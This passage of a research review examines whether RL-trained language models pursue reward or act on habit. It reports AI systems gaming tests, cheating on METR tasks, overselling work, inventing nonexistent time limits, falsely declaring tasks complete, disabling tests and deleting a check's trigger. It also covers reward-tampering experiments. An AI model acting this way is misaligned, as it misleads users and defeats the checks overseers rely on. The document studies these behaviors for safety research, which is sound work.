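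Training scores alone can't distinguish the three kinds of model, so Mallen and Shlegeris consider *implicit priors*, their term for everything other than reward that makes one kind more likely than another. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of narrow ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than goals closely related to reward, which favors schemers. Habits tied to particular cues are quick to use, which favors kludges. Schemers also need an extra step of reasoning ("score well, because it will help later"). Training may never exercise that step, in which case a schemer could lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

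These considerations support different conclusions, and the model has no common scale for weighing them. The counting argument, for example, uses the number of goals that lead to scheming as a guide to their combined probability, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Such a scale would have to come from experiments on how networks learn.

### Reward, return and staying in use

Most discussion of this threat assumes that the model pursues reward on the episode. Mallen's essay *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) argues that anyone who finds this plausible should also find several related goals plausible, because they are about as simple and don't require reasoning about distant consequences.

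A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* is the familiar case. Given the faulty program and its tests, it does whatever makes the final run succeed. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the reward used in the update, it would exploit the bug, even if the tests then failed and the logged score was low. An episode can also be smaller than a conversation. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the checking is its own episode, and a model that seeks reward for checking has no incentive to hide its earlier mistakes.

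A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants each individual action to be reinforced as strongly as possible. In the simplest algorithms, the strength depends on the action's *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is again the discount on later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, which every action shares if $\gamma$ is 1, so this goal and reward on the episode lead to the same behavior. The two goals can lead to different behavior when actions are scored separately. Suppose a grader scores each of two actions, and $\gamma$ is 0. The model can start by writing notes, which score 0.2 and raise the score of the next action from 0.3 to 0.9, or it can start with something impressive that scores 0.6 and doesn't help the next action. A model that wants reward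 on the episode writes the notes, for a total of 1.1 instead of 0.9. A model that wants return on the action does the impressive thing, because it scores 0.6 instead of 0.2. Mallen thinks this kind of model may be somewhat safer, since it is hard to seize power in one action, but isn't very reassured because the model might still cooperate with itself across actions.

A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the model that people use. Suppose developers credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful inside a sealed test environment. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept. A deployment influence seeker should refuse, because developers who saw it accept would retrain it or decline to release it. (Researchers call such offers "honest tests", and how much they can reveal is part of the dispute over whether models want reward as an end or as a means.)

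This last type weakens the case for reward-seeking in particular. Once the diagram includes developers who test a model before releasing it, reward is no longer the only route to influence, and a model that takes every reward can lose influence. Developers who repeatedly remove models they catch seeking reward might end up with a model that behaves well in order to stay in use. Mallen concludes that reward on the episode is not special among these goals, and expects mixtures with blurred boundaries in practice.

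### One goal for every environment

The main argument that training produces a general goal rather than a bundle of habits is that a general goal can still earn reward in new environments where the habits fail. Suppose a model has learned to edit test files, but its next training environment has no test files and instead scores the speed of a program. If the model already knows what kind of action would score well there, episodes in which it acts on that knowledge earn more reward, and the updates strengthen its tendency to do so. The same can happen in each later environment.

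Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with pretraining. A network learning to predict text could memorize each passage, but it also accumulates general knowledge, because every passage strengthens knowledge that helps with many others. They acknowledge that the argument weakens if training isn't very varied. If developers used thousands of programming problems but scored them in only a handful of ways, one narrow motive for each scoring method could be enough to score well.

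### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this reasoning into mathematics. It divides episodes into those in which the model reasons about reward and then acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. The average reward in an environment is

$$\bar r = q\,g + (1-q)\,h.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward, $g$ is its average reward when it does (the *reward-seeking skill*), and $h$ is its average reward when it doesn't (the *local skill*). The difference $g-h$ is the *skill gap*. Training can change $q$, $g$ and $h$, and the *learnability* of each sets how fast it changes.

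The update rules below are a reconstruction from the verbal description of the model, and the numbers that follow are illustrative. Give each quantity a logit, as in the example of test editing. One small step of training then changes the logits by

$$\Delta_q = a_q\,q(1-q)(g-h), \qquad \Delta_g = a_g\,q\,g(1-g), \qquad \Delta_h = a_h\,(1-q)\,h(1-h),$$

where $a_q$, $a_g$ and $a_h$ are the learnabilities. The rule for $q$ is the earlier formula for editing tests, with "reason about reward" in place of "edit". The other two contain $q$ and $1-q$ because a model improves a skill only by using it.

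Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of episodes, averages 0.8 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't, and the three learnabilities are equal. Because the model rarely reasons about reward, the first step raises the logit of $q$ by only $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.3 \approx 0.003$ in units of the learnability. The same step raises the logit of $h$ by $0.99 \times 0.25 \approx 0.25$, more than 80 times as much. By the time the local skill has caught up at 0.8, reward-seeking has risen from 1% of episodes to only 1.01%. After that the skill gap is negative, and training pushes reward-seeking back down.

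Now suppose there are $N$ such environments, and the model uses the same habit of reasoning about reward in all of them. Every environment reinforces that habit, so $a_q$ becomes $N a_q$, but both skills still have to be learned separately in each environment. With 100 environments, reward-seeking rises to about 6% of episodes, then declines once the local skills catch up. With 200, it passes half of all episodes while the local skills are still at about 0.63, and then takes over almost completely. The change happens at about 120 environments, a number that *Physics of RL* calls the *critical diversity*.

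If the model starts out reasoning about reward in 0.1% of episodes instead of 1%, the critical diversity rises to about 1,200. *Physics of RL* reports the same general pattern, with critical diversity plotted against starting probability forming close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. However rare the reasoning is at first, enough diversity can make up for it. Reward-seeking can also win without an initial skill gap if the model gets better at it quickly enough. In the example above, fewer than half as many environments are enough if the reward-seeking skill transfers between them along with the habit.

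The result depends heavily on how little the local skills transfer. Suppose that 5% of each improvement in a local skill carries over to every other environment. Training on $N$ environments then speeds up the learning of local skills by a factor of $1 + 0.05(N-1)$. It speeds up the learning of the reward-seeking habit by a factor of $N$, but the ratio between the two factors never exceeds 20. Reward-seeking needs a ratio of about 120 to win, so the local skills win no matter how many environments the developers add.

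Skills other than reward-seeking can plausibly transfer widely, since reading instructions carefully and checking arithmetic help in nearly every programming task. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example, and the person who replied agreed that much of the abstract reasoning developers hope for also transfers widely without being reward-seeking. Broad training can therefore produce a model that is competent across many tasks without pursuing reward. The post's simulations, with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity, assume that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

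*Physics of RL* also assumes that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. This is unrealistic, as the post acknowledges, because a model that intends to please a grader still has to write the program. Removing the assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win out over habits, since it could use all the skills the model had learned without thinking about reward.

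### Habits are quicker to find and cheaper to run

Defenders of the heuristics view can reply that a model will find a useful habit long before it works out how its grader operates. In the toy model, this is the claim that $q$ starts very low. Variety can compensate for a low $q$, assuming $q$ isn't zero, which is reasonable for a language model that has read about graders.

The solution a model learns can still depend on which strategies it explores first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the group Geodesic Research, describes this as a "rich-get-richer" effect. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that tries a certain hack early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. They say their diagram won't be much help in predicting motives if training depends this much on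 its history.

Habits also take less computation than reasoning about reward. A model that goes straight to the test file, for example, doesn't first have to work out what the grader will check. The toy model leaves out this difference, and a commenter on *Physics of RL* asked for a term for it. Suppose that reasoning about reward lowers a model's reward by 0.1 per episode, perhaps because developers penalize long answers. The initial advantage of reward-seeking then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the critical diversity rises from about 120 to about 300. If the reduction is 0.3 or more, reward-seeking has no initial advantage, and training doesn't favor it at any diversity unless its skill improves very quickly. *Physics of RL* does say that its claim that reward-seeking always scores well ignores penalties on the length of reasoning.

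The same commenter noted that there could also be an opposite effect. If every skill a model learns uses some of its capacity, one general skill may use less than hundreds of local ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much developers penalize reasoning and how close the network is to the limit of what it can store.

A reward-seeker could also avoid most of the extra reasoning by relying on habits. Mallen notes that a model can store the results of earlier reasoning and behave as though it wants reward without working out how to get it each time. It would reason explicitly only in unfamiliar situations. This makes a reward-seeker more competitive, but the model then seldom reasons about reward in training, which leaves less of that reasoning for updates to strengthen or observers to see.

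### Favored, or only not ruled out

These arguments show that reward-seeking is compatible with ordinary training, but not that training favors it. In the behavioral selection model, a schemer and a well-chosen kludge do as well as a reward-seeker, so the case that training favors reward-seeking depends on its usefulness in new environments. The toy model makes that case precise, but the case holds only if the habit of thinking about reward transfers much better than the skills it competes with.

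Mallen and Shlegeris observe that even after reinforcement learning, current language models seem to behave largely as pretraining left them, and many probably finish training without ever trying hacks that would have earned reward. They suggest treating a motive's fit with training as evidence that makes it more likely, without assuming that the best-fitting motive will result. They expect pretraining to matter less as companies do more reinforcement learning, in which case the argument for reward-seeking will apply better to future models than to present ones. In *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the diagram leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own motives, which could turn out to be the main influence on them.

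*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment on transfer. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward is known to help, and finetune language models until they reason that way fairly often. They would then train on one environment at a time and measure how much each skill and the reasoning about reward transfer to the others. They would also train on many environments together and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting probability, as the toy model predicts.

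*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) offers some related evidence, although it measured hacking and not the motive behind it. The researchers trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many programming environments where cheating was possible. They designed some of these to include as many different hacks as possible, so that memorizing a few widely useful tricks wouldn't be enough. Both models hacked reliably during training and went on to cheat in similar situations that they hadn't trained on, including a test of playing chess against the program Stockfish. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before it did so, while Kimi didn't. But both models also passed up shortcuts that the researchers thought were obvious, and often didn't try very hard to exploit an environment. A general reward-seeker of the kind that the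 toy model predicts should have taken more of those shortcuts, at least where it noticed them, while purely local habits shouldn't have carried over to chess.

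## The view that models pursue reward in some settings and act on habit in others

The mixed results from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS are hard to explain if a model must either always pursue reward or always act on habit. In 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that one model can do both. On this view, it pursues reward in situations that resemble its training tasks, and elsewhere it mostly does what its users want, apart from some annoying habits. The essay followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had interfered with live systems outside their test environments. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

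### A model that cheated too often to measure

The essay's main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an independent AI evaluator, tested Sol in June 2026 to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure.

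METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

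| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It also notes that the prompts in the testing software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

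nostalgebraist argues that Sol would be nearly useless for ordinary work if it reacted to every task by looking for a way to cheat. He uses it almost every day and reports practically no cheating. It writes the code he asks for and leaves the tests alone, to the point that he often has to push it to delete outdated ones. He considered whether OpenAI's safeguards might be stopping attempts to cheat before he saw them, but he can't recall them ever interrupting his work with Sol. He does see Sol leave out flaws in its own work that it probably could have mentioned, and spend too much effort on small points that are easy to verify.

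### Reflexes and pursuit

nostalgebraist separates *reward-instilled reflexes* from *flexible reward-pursuit*. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns during a conversation, while reward-pursuit changes with the evidence about what will earn reward. Suppose the model that edits its tests reads that the grader will use a separate copy of the test files. If the editing is a reflex, the model will edit them anyway, but if it is pursuing reward, it will stop, because the edit no longer helps, and look for another way to pass.

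He thinks that nearly all the bad behavior that reinforcement learning has caused in everyday use is reflexive. His main example is the writing style of language models. He suspects that AI companies train them with language-model judges that reward certain phrases in almost any context, so the models use those phrases everywhere. If a user objects, Claude Fable 5 can accurately explain why the phrases don't work on that user but keeps using them, whereas a model trying to please the user would stop.

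Persistence of this kind is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because the model might be pursuing the approval of the judge from its training rather than the user's. nostalgebraist replies that a judge of user satisfaction would see the user's complaint in the transcript, so a model that understood this judge well would still change its style. But he also suspects that the real judges only check whether certain features are present. A model pursuing such a judge's approval would keep the phrases too. To distinguish habit from pursuit of the judge's approval, researchers would need to change what the model believes about the judge, which is roughly what Højmark and colleagues did.

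### Situations that look graded

According to nostalgebraist, models flexibly pursue reward mainly in *graded episodes*, tasks that look as though a grader will score the result, typically benchmarks and training environments. He thinks models can usually recognize these tasks, since a person could sort a shuffled mix of benchmark prompts and nostalgebraist's own messages with almost no mistakes. He compares the models to people who looked for loopholes in school exams but don't look for a secret marking scheme at work.

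He noticed a similar contrast when he used language models, mostly Claude, to improve something by repeated attempts. If he showed the model a score after each attempt, it focused narrowly on the score and found solutions that raised it but missed the point. He then gave the model the scoring criteria without any scores and asked it to use its own judgment. The new solutions perhaps scored slightly lower, but he found them much better.

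*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes a comparable problem in coding work where users judge progress by a visible score. In a simple classification task, the agents could read a file containing the correct answers, and users repeatedly pressed them to raise their score on it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within 10 rounds. The users' pressure may have mattered as much as the visible score, so the result doesn't confirm nostalgebraist's explanation. But the paper does describe a realistic way for ordinary work to become something like a graded episode.

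nostalgebraist presents the idea as a hypothesis and says he doesn't know whether it is true. Testing it would be fairly easy, because researchers could give a model the same task with and without the signs of a grader and compare what it does.

### How training could split a model's behavior

*RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026) proposes a mechanism, without new experiments. If a training environment rewards cheating, the update has a general effect ("cheating is fine") and a conditional one ("cheating is fine in situations like this"). Training in other environments counteracts the general effect, but part of the conditional one remains.

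Suppose the logit for cheating is the sum of a part shared across settings and a part specific to each setting. The logit starts at −2 in both coding tasks and conversations, so the model cheats about 12% of the time in each. Training on hackable coding tasks raises the shared part and the coding part by 2 each. The model now cheats in 88% of coding tasks. It also cheats in 50% of conversations, by misleading people, although it was never rewarded for this in conversations. Training on conversations then penalizes cheating just as strongly, lowering the shared part and the conversation part by 2 each. The changes to the shared part cancel out, which leaves cheating at 50% in coding tasks and 2% in conversations.

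Anthropic deliberately produced such a split by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments that it knew to be hackable. The model took harmful or deceptive actions when it expected them to be rewarded, but appeared well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader. One network can therefore contain both patterns. Because Anthropic selected the environments for their flaws, we can't infer from this result how strong the split is in models that the public uses.

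The calculation works equally well whether the cheating is a habit or a plan, so it explains why behavior differs between settings but not why the cheating would be reflexive in one and flexible in another. nostalgebraist argues that models learn only as much flexibility as they need to score well. A fixed habit is enough if the same phrases earn a high score from a judge every time, but if each programming environment has different weaknesses, the model has to work out a new hack each time.

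Betley contrasts split personas with the idea that a single persona works out what each grader wants. In Betley's example, a model is trained to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contains the word "banana". Betley thinks the model simply learns to behave differently when the word appears, and doubts that it imagines a grader who likes short answers about bananas. The split-persona account has trouble explaining why some models talk more about graders as reinforcement learning goes on. Betley suggests, with about 30% confidence, that this happens because "the grader wants this" is a convenient justification for almost any misbehavior. One of Højmark's co-authors replied that this is probably part of the explanation, but that reasoning about graders also seems to earn models more reward by the end of training, even when they aren't misbehaving.

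### Misbehavior in long, difficult work

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, reports much worse behavior in everyday use, mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped before they had finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, it said it had kept the old versions for compatibility. On some kinds of task, Greenblatt has seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

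nostalgebraist considers these behaviors reflexes, because they continue after the user has made clear that they are unwelcome. Greenblatt's interpretation is similar in part. He describes a fairly general tendency to seek *apparent* success, but suspects that most of the behavior comes from a kludge of motivations that did well in training. He doubts that the models are consciously working toward a single goal.

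Some of the details don't fit a fixed habit, however. To stop the models from finishing early, Greenblatt tried a strongly worded instruction, a checklist, a second model as reviewer, and a rule that the model could exit only after declaring the task complete. The models ignored the instruction, skipped parts of the checklist, told the reviewer about time limits that didn't exist, and sometimes falsely declared the task complete. They kept stopping early but got around each obstacle differently, and nostalgebraist's definition counts that kind of adaptation as pursuit. On the other hand, when Greenblatt asked whether a model had followed all its instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't, though a model trying to appear successful would have had good reason to say yes.

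Greenblatt also found cheating much more common on very hard tasks that a program can't cleanly grade. This is some evidence against the graded-episode hypothesis if a visible, automatic score is what triggers the pursuit of reward. The finding fits the hypothesis better if a long task with no human involvement is enough to make a model act as it did in training.

### One motive in different circumstances

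Bronson Schoen, another of Højmark's co-authors, replied to nostalgebraist that evidence from many models increasingly favors the view that they adapt to what they believe the grader wants. He thought the essay gave too much weight to one person's experience, and that most people who use these models for coding would say the models reward hack fairly regularly. nostalgebraist answered that he was already convinced that models adapt to graders. He said his argument was about how behavior depends on context, and that regular hacking in everyday coding was consistent with it. Schoen considered this a much weaker claim than the essay had seemed to make.

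People still disagree about how much of the behavior in everyday use is reward-pursuit. nostalgebraist was impressed that Sol had become very good at discussing software design without its cheating carrying over. He thought no automatic test could have taught it this skill. Schoen also questioned the inference from Sol's good behavior, and thought it likely that companies train the skill directly, using language models to grade answers against written criteria. If so, design discussions may be closer to Sol's training than they appear, and a grader could have rewarded its good behavior there.

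Other commenters suggested ways for one motive to produce both patterns. Cheating is risky, so a model might use it only as a last resort. Suppose a hack escapes detection 70% of the time and gets no reward otherwise. A reward-seeker that expects an honest attempt at a routine task to succeed 95% of the time should work honestly. If it expects an honest attempt at one of METR's longest tasks to succeed only 20% of the time, it should cheat. The same policy would then look honest to nostalgebraist and dishonest to METR, even though the model perceives the two situations the same way. This also fits Greenblatt's experience with very hard tasks, although a habit of cheating when stuck would fit just as well.

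Another commenter pointed out that it is hard to guess what will score well on realistic tasks with complicated grading. A reward-seeker that can't guess may do best by giving the user what they asked for, so much of a model's ordinary helpfulness could be reward-seeking. A third commenter attributed the contrast to supervision, because training episodes tend to be long and unsupervised, while a person chatting with a model corrects it every few minutes. That commenter had told a coding agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed. The agent reported success hours later, but it had disabled 15 of the tests and written fixed answers for 10 others.

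Researchers would have to vary difficulty, supervision and the presence of a score independently to separate these explanations. In anecdotes, these factors usually change together. For example, nostalgebraist's design discussions have no score and involve constant contact with a person, while METR's tasks have a score and can be much harder.

### Counting cases in real sessions

Transluce, an AI research organization, used a language model to check 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misbehavior. *Overselling* meant telling the user that work was more complete or better tested than it was. *Monitor evasion* meant weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests. Transluce called a case severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. In the public sessions, which were one part of the data, about 1.8% contained severe overselling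 and 1.9% severe monitor evasion.

These rates help explain why developers' experiences differ. If every session carried a 1.9% risk of severe monitor evasion, a developer would have an 85% chance of at least one case in 100 sessions. But almost half of the severe cases came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions included explicit rules about code review. The rate for everyone else may be closer to 1%. Many sessions also had no review process for the agent to evade. A careful daily user could easily see no severe cases for months while someone who works differently saw them often.

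Personal experience is a particularly poor guide to overselling, because a user who believes a false report doesn't know that anything went wrong. Transluce's method could compare an agent's claims with the record of what it had run. It probably still undercounted, because lies of omission were hard to detect and a case counted as severe only if the transcript alone could prove the misbehavior.

Measuring how often agents do these things doesn't identify their motive. Agents that disabled checks often wrote that this was "pragmatic" or expedient, especially when they considered the change minor. That could be a habit of finishing quickly or a rationalization for something that scored well in training. Sometimes the agents adapted. In one session, a check stopped an agent from making changes directly, so the agent deleted the check's trigger.

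### A difference of degree

Several commenters doubted that reflexes and pursuit differ in kind. One suggested that more varied training would make a model's reflexes respond to more features of the situation, until they could not be clearly distinguished from reasoning about what to do. Another said that everything a model does is a heuristic, and that searching for an answer key is a natural heuristic for problems that seem to have one. nostalgebraist acknowledged that his distinction might be between two fuzzy categories.

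The test-editing example can be extended in the same way. A model might edit the tests whenever they fail, or only when no reviewer will read the changes. It might edit whichever file seems to determine the score, whatever that file is called. Or it might read the instructions, work out what someone will check, and do whatever passes. Each version responds to more kinds of evidence than the one before, and there is no obvious point where habit ends and pursuit begins. Where a model falls on this scale matters because the simplest version is harmless in an environment with no test files, while the most flexible one will look for something else to exploit.

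Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting, and they treat it as a property of a model on a specified kind of input rather than a trait that a model has or lacks. A high score for reward-seeking on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will discuss software design, and months of pleasant design discussions are equally weak evidence about how it will handle a failing test unsupervised.

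## Experiments in which models could interfere with their own reward

In ordinary coding sessions, a model rarely has to choose between doing its task and taking the reward, so some researchers build settings where it does. They let the model alter its own score by editing the grader, writing its own grade or overwriting a stored number. This looks like the most direct way to test the two explanations. A model that pursues reward should tamper with its score, because no other route to a high score is as reliable, while a model that has only learned heuristics about bugs and tests has no reason to.

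In practice, both predictions can fail. A model that wants reward may not notice that it can alter the signal, or may expect to be caught. A model that doesn't want reward can still learn to tamper out of habit if tampering has been rewarded before. The most informative result would be a model that gives up its task to tamper in settings where tampering has never been rewarded, which is close to Turner's criteria.

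### Eight trials in 33,000

Turner reads the tampering rate in Anthropic's 2024 study, 8 in about 33,000 trials, as a sign that models don't care about the signal. But tampering may also have been too hard to discover, or too unlike anything the model had practiced, for the study to be a fair test. Let $d$ be the probability that the model notices it could tamper in a given trial, and $w$ the probability that it then does so. The reported rate is the product:

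$$d \cdot w = \frac{8}{33{,}000} \approx 0.00024$$

If the model noticed in every trial that it could tamper with its reward, it did so about once in 4,000 trials, and Turner is right. If it noticed in only one trial in 2,000, it tampered in about half of the cases where it knew it could. Researchers could bring $d$, the probability that the model notices, close to 1 by truthfully telling it that it can alter its reward.

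According to *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a paper on how models can exploit training from human feedback, training never used the files the model edited. Editing them therefore couldn't earn real reward, so training couldn't reinforce it. If training did reward tampering, a low starting rate would only delay its growth. With the rewards from the test-editing example, the formula predicts that a model with a starting rate of 8 in 33,000 would tamper half the time after about 8,300 updates, compared with about 220 for a model starting at 1 in 100.

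An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues suggests that familiarity with a cheat strongly affects whether models use it. Before reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles, they trained three small models on 2,000 worked examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. With the original examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating, Llama-3.2-3B had cheated in fewer than 20% of its answers. With the new mixtures, it reached about 80% at all three ratios, and sooner at the higher ones. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture and at roughly half of its answers with the other two. However, these models were copying a trick they had seen, and Turner's criteria exclude behavior that comes from finetuning on demonstrations of reward maximization.

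Tampering is also common when the grader is an ordinary file in the working folder. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tests agents that build machine-learning models. Without being told to cheat, the agents tried to change the evaluation code or how it reported results in half of the episodes, though none tried to leak test data into training. When the evaluator was locked, no attempt to interfere with it succeeded. The benchmark counts every proposed change to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some may have been innocent repairs, but when the script was editable, the reported scores were often well above the true ones. An agent in the habit of editing any file that blocks its progress would behave this way even if it had no interest in reward.

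### Rewriting the tests during training

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked how tampering developed from the first training step. They trained Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming puzzles. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but the instructions never suggested this.

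Many answers rewrote the tests from the first step. Most of these received little reward, because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program failed. After about 10 steps, both models tried to solve the puzzles instead, but seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail, and this soon became their main strategy. All five runs of each model went through the same three phases.

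Wu and Tang call the first phase "failed hacking", but the models could also have been writing tests alongside code out of habit, since a model trying to get reward would be unlikely to write tests that its own program can't pass. In the last phase, the models may have worked out what would pass, or they may have produced the print statements by chance, and the training updates then made them more common.

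Whether and when the models returned to tampering depended on how much reward they earned from honest work. On easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, while Llama solved fewer and did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and the lower they set the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. This roughly matches the test-editing formula, in which the push toward tampering grows with the difference between the rewards for tampering and for honest work.

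The researchers then compared the models' internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed in one idea, such as taking an illegitimate shortcut or knowing that someone will check the work. They used the difference in activity as a signal for that idea. For a randomly chosen pair of answers, one with tampering and one without, the shortcut signal was higher in the tampering answer 97% of the time. Signals for unrelated qualities such as verbosity did little better than chance, at 51–57%. The signals for deception and awareness of evaluation tracked tampering less closely than the shortcut signal did.

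Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent tampering mainly as "opportunistic shortcut-taking". This only somewhat favors the habit explanation, because a model that always expects a grader should have about as strong an awareness signal when it works honestly as when it tampers. We would therefore see a weak correlation between awareness and tampering under either explanation. The experiment meets some of Turner's conditions, because tampering arose without demonstrations and altered the function that set the reward. But the models faced only programming puzzles, and a correct program earned as much as a rewritten test, so they never had to choose between the reward and the task.

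### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let models write their own reward, so the models did not have to discover a way to interfere with it. "Wireheading", an older word for tampering with one's own reward signal, comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated electrodes implanted in their brains.

Africa and Ting begin with a proof. Suppose that reward lies between 0 and 1, that a tampering action always earns 1, and that honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. With a discount of $\gamma$ on later rewards, tampering forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Acting honestly once and doing the best possible thing afterwards is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

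$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and honest work earns 0.2, tampering is worth 10 and one honest step followed by tampering is worth 9.2. Like the theorems about value iteration, the proof shows which policy is best but not that a learner will find it.

Africa and Ting used the REINFORCE algorithm to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the model wrote an answer and an outside score set its reward. In two other conditions, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1. That grade set the reward in one of them, while the outside score still set it in the other.

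When Llama's own grades set its reward, that reward rose to about 0.95 on summaries while its true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. The average gap between grade and true score was about 0.92 when grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. The 0.55 gap may partly reflect strict scoring, because the true score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few words with it. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when grades set the reward and close to zero or negative when they didn't.

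A learned shortcut fully explains these results. Both self-grading conditions used the same prompt, so a model couldn't tell from its input whether its grade counted. Their results differed because the updates strengthened high grades only when those grades set the reward. Those updates would also strengthen whatever answer came before a high grade, good or bad, which may be why Llama's summaries were so poor.

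The experiment doesn't meet Turner's criteria either. The model can influence the signal by grading itself, but it could write a good answer and still award itself full marks. Mistral did roughly this on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of answers right. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it. That would be tampering for something other than reward.

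### Tampering that costs reward

The proof assumed that tampering pays better than anything else. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a game in which solving the task pays more. A small network, not a language model, has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, and a little less the longer it takes. The agent also has three "needs", for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and satisfying it earns reward equal to the drop in

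$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2.$$

At the start, $D = 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. An extra action, pressing a button, resets all three needs to zero, so pressing it immediately earns 0.75. As the needs grow back, the agent loses as much reward as the next press returns, so it can't get more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode, however often it presses. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the game, and in every one the best route that both pressed the button and reached the goal earned at least 1.46. A good reward maximizer would therefore press once or twice and then solve the task.

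The trained agents didn't do this. With the reset action available, 2 of 80 training runs learned to solve the game, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, none of 20 runs succeeded with the action and all 20 did without it. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run of the first game succeeded.

The agents with the reset action ended up choosing almost at random among their seven actions. They therefore tampered often, pressing the button about once every seven steps, but earned much less reward than they could have. Judged only by how often they tampered, they would seem to pursue reward, even though they had failed to learn how to get it. These networks were small and had no concept of a grader, so they are weak evidence about what a language model wants. But they do show that frequent tampering need not come from pursuing reward, and that an easily found button can disrupt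 learning instead of attracting an agent that understands its value.

### Whether tampering carries over

A model that pursues reward should apply what it learns about one weak grader to others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) tested this with four "vulnerability games", each containing a flaw that the instructions didn't tell the model to exploit. In the reward-tampering game, the model could change an exposed score field. In the other three, it could behave unsafely except in situations that looked like tests, copy text to raise its score on an automatic metric, or claim that its wrong answers were correct.

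Models often learned to exploit the flaws, and their normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while they did. The exploits transferred between settings in "structured but limited ways". Student models also learned them from a teacher model's answers. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, apparently a 2025 version of the same research with five games, made the stronger claim that the exploits were "generalizable skills".

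Limited transfer is closer to what we would expect if the model had learned a habit. A model that understood the score field as one example of a weak grader should have tried to exploit the other games too, where it could see how. Transfer to students is also easy to explain by imitation, since a student can copy the behavior without ever having earned reward for it. The score-field game does meet Turner's condition about influencing the signal, but learning the trick in that game is very different from choosing reward over the task in many different settings.

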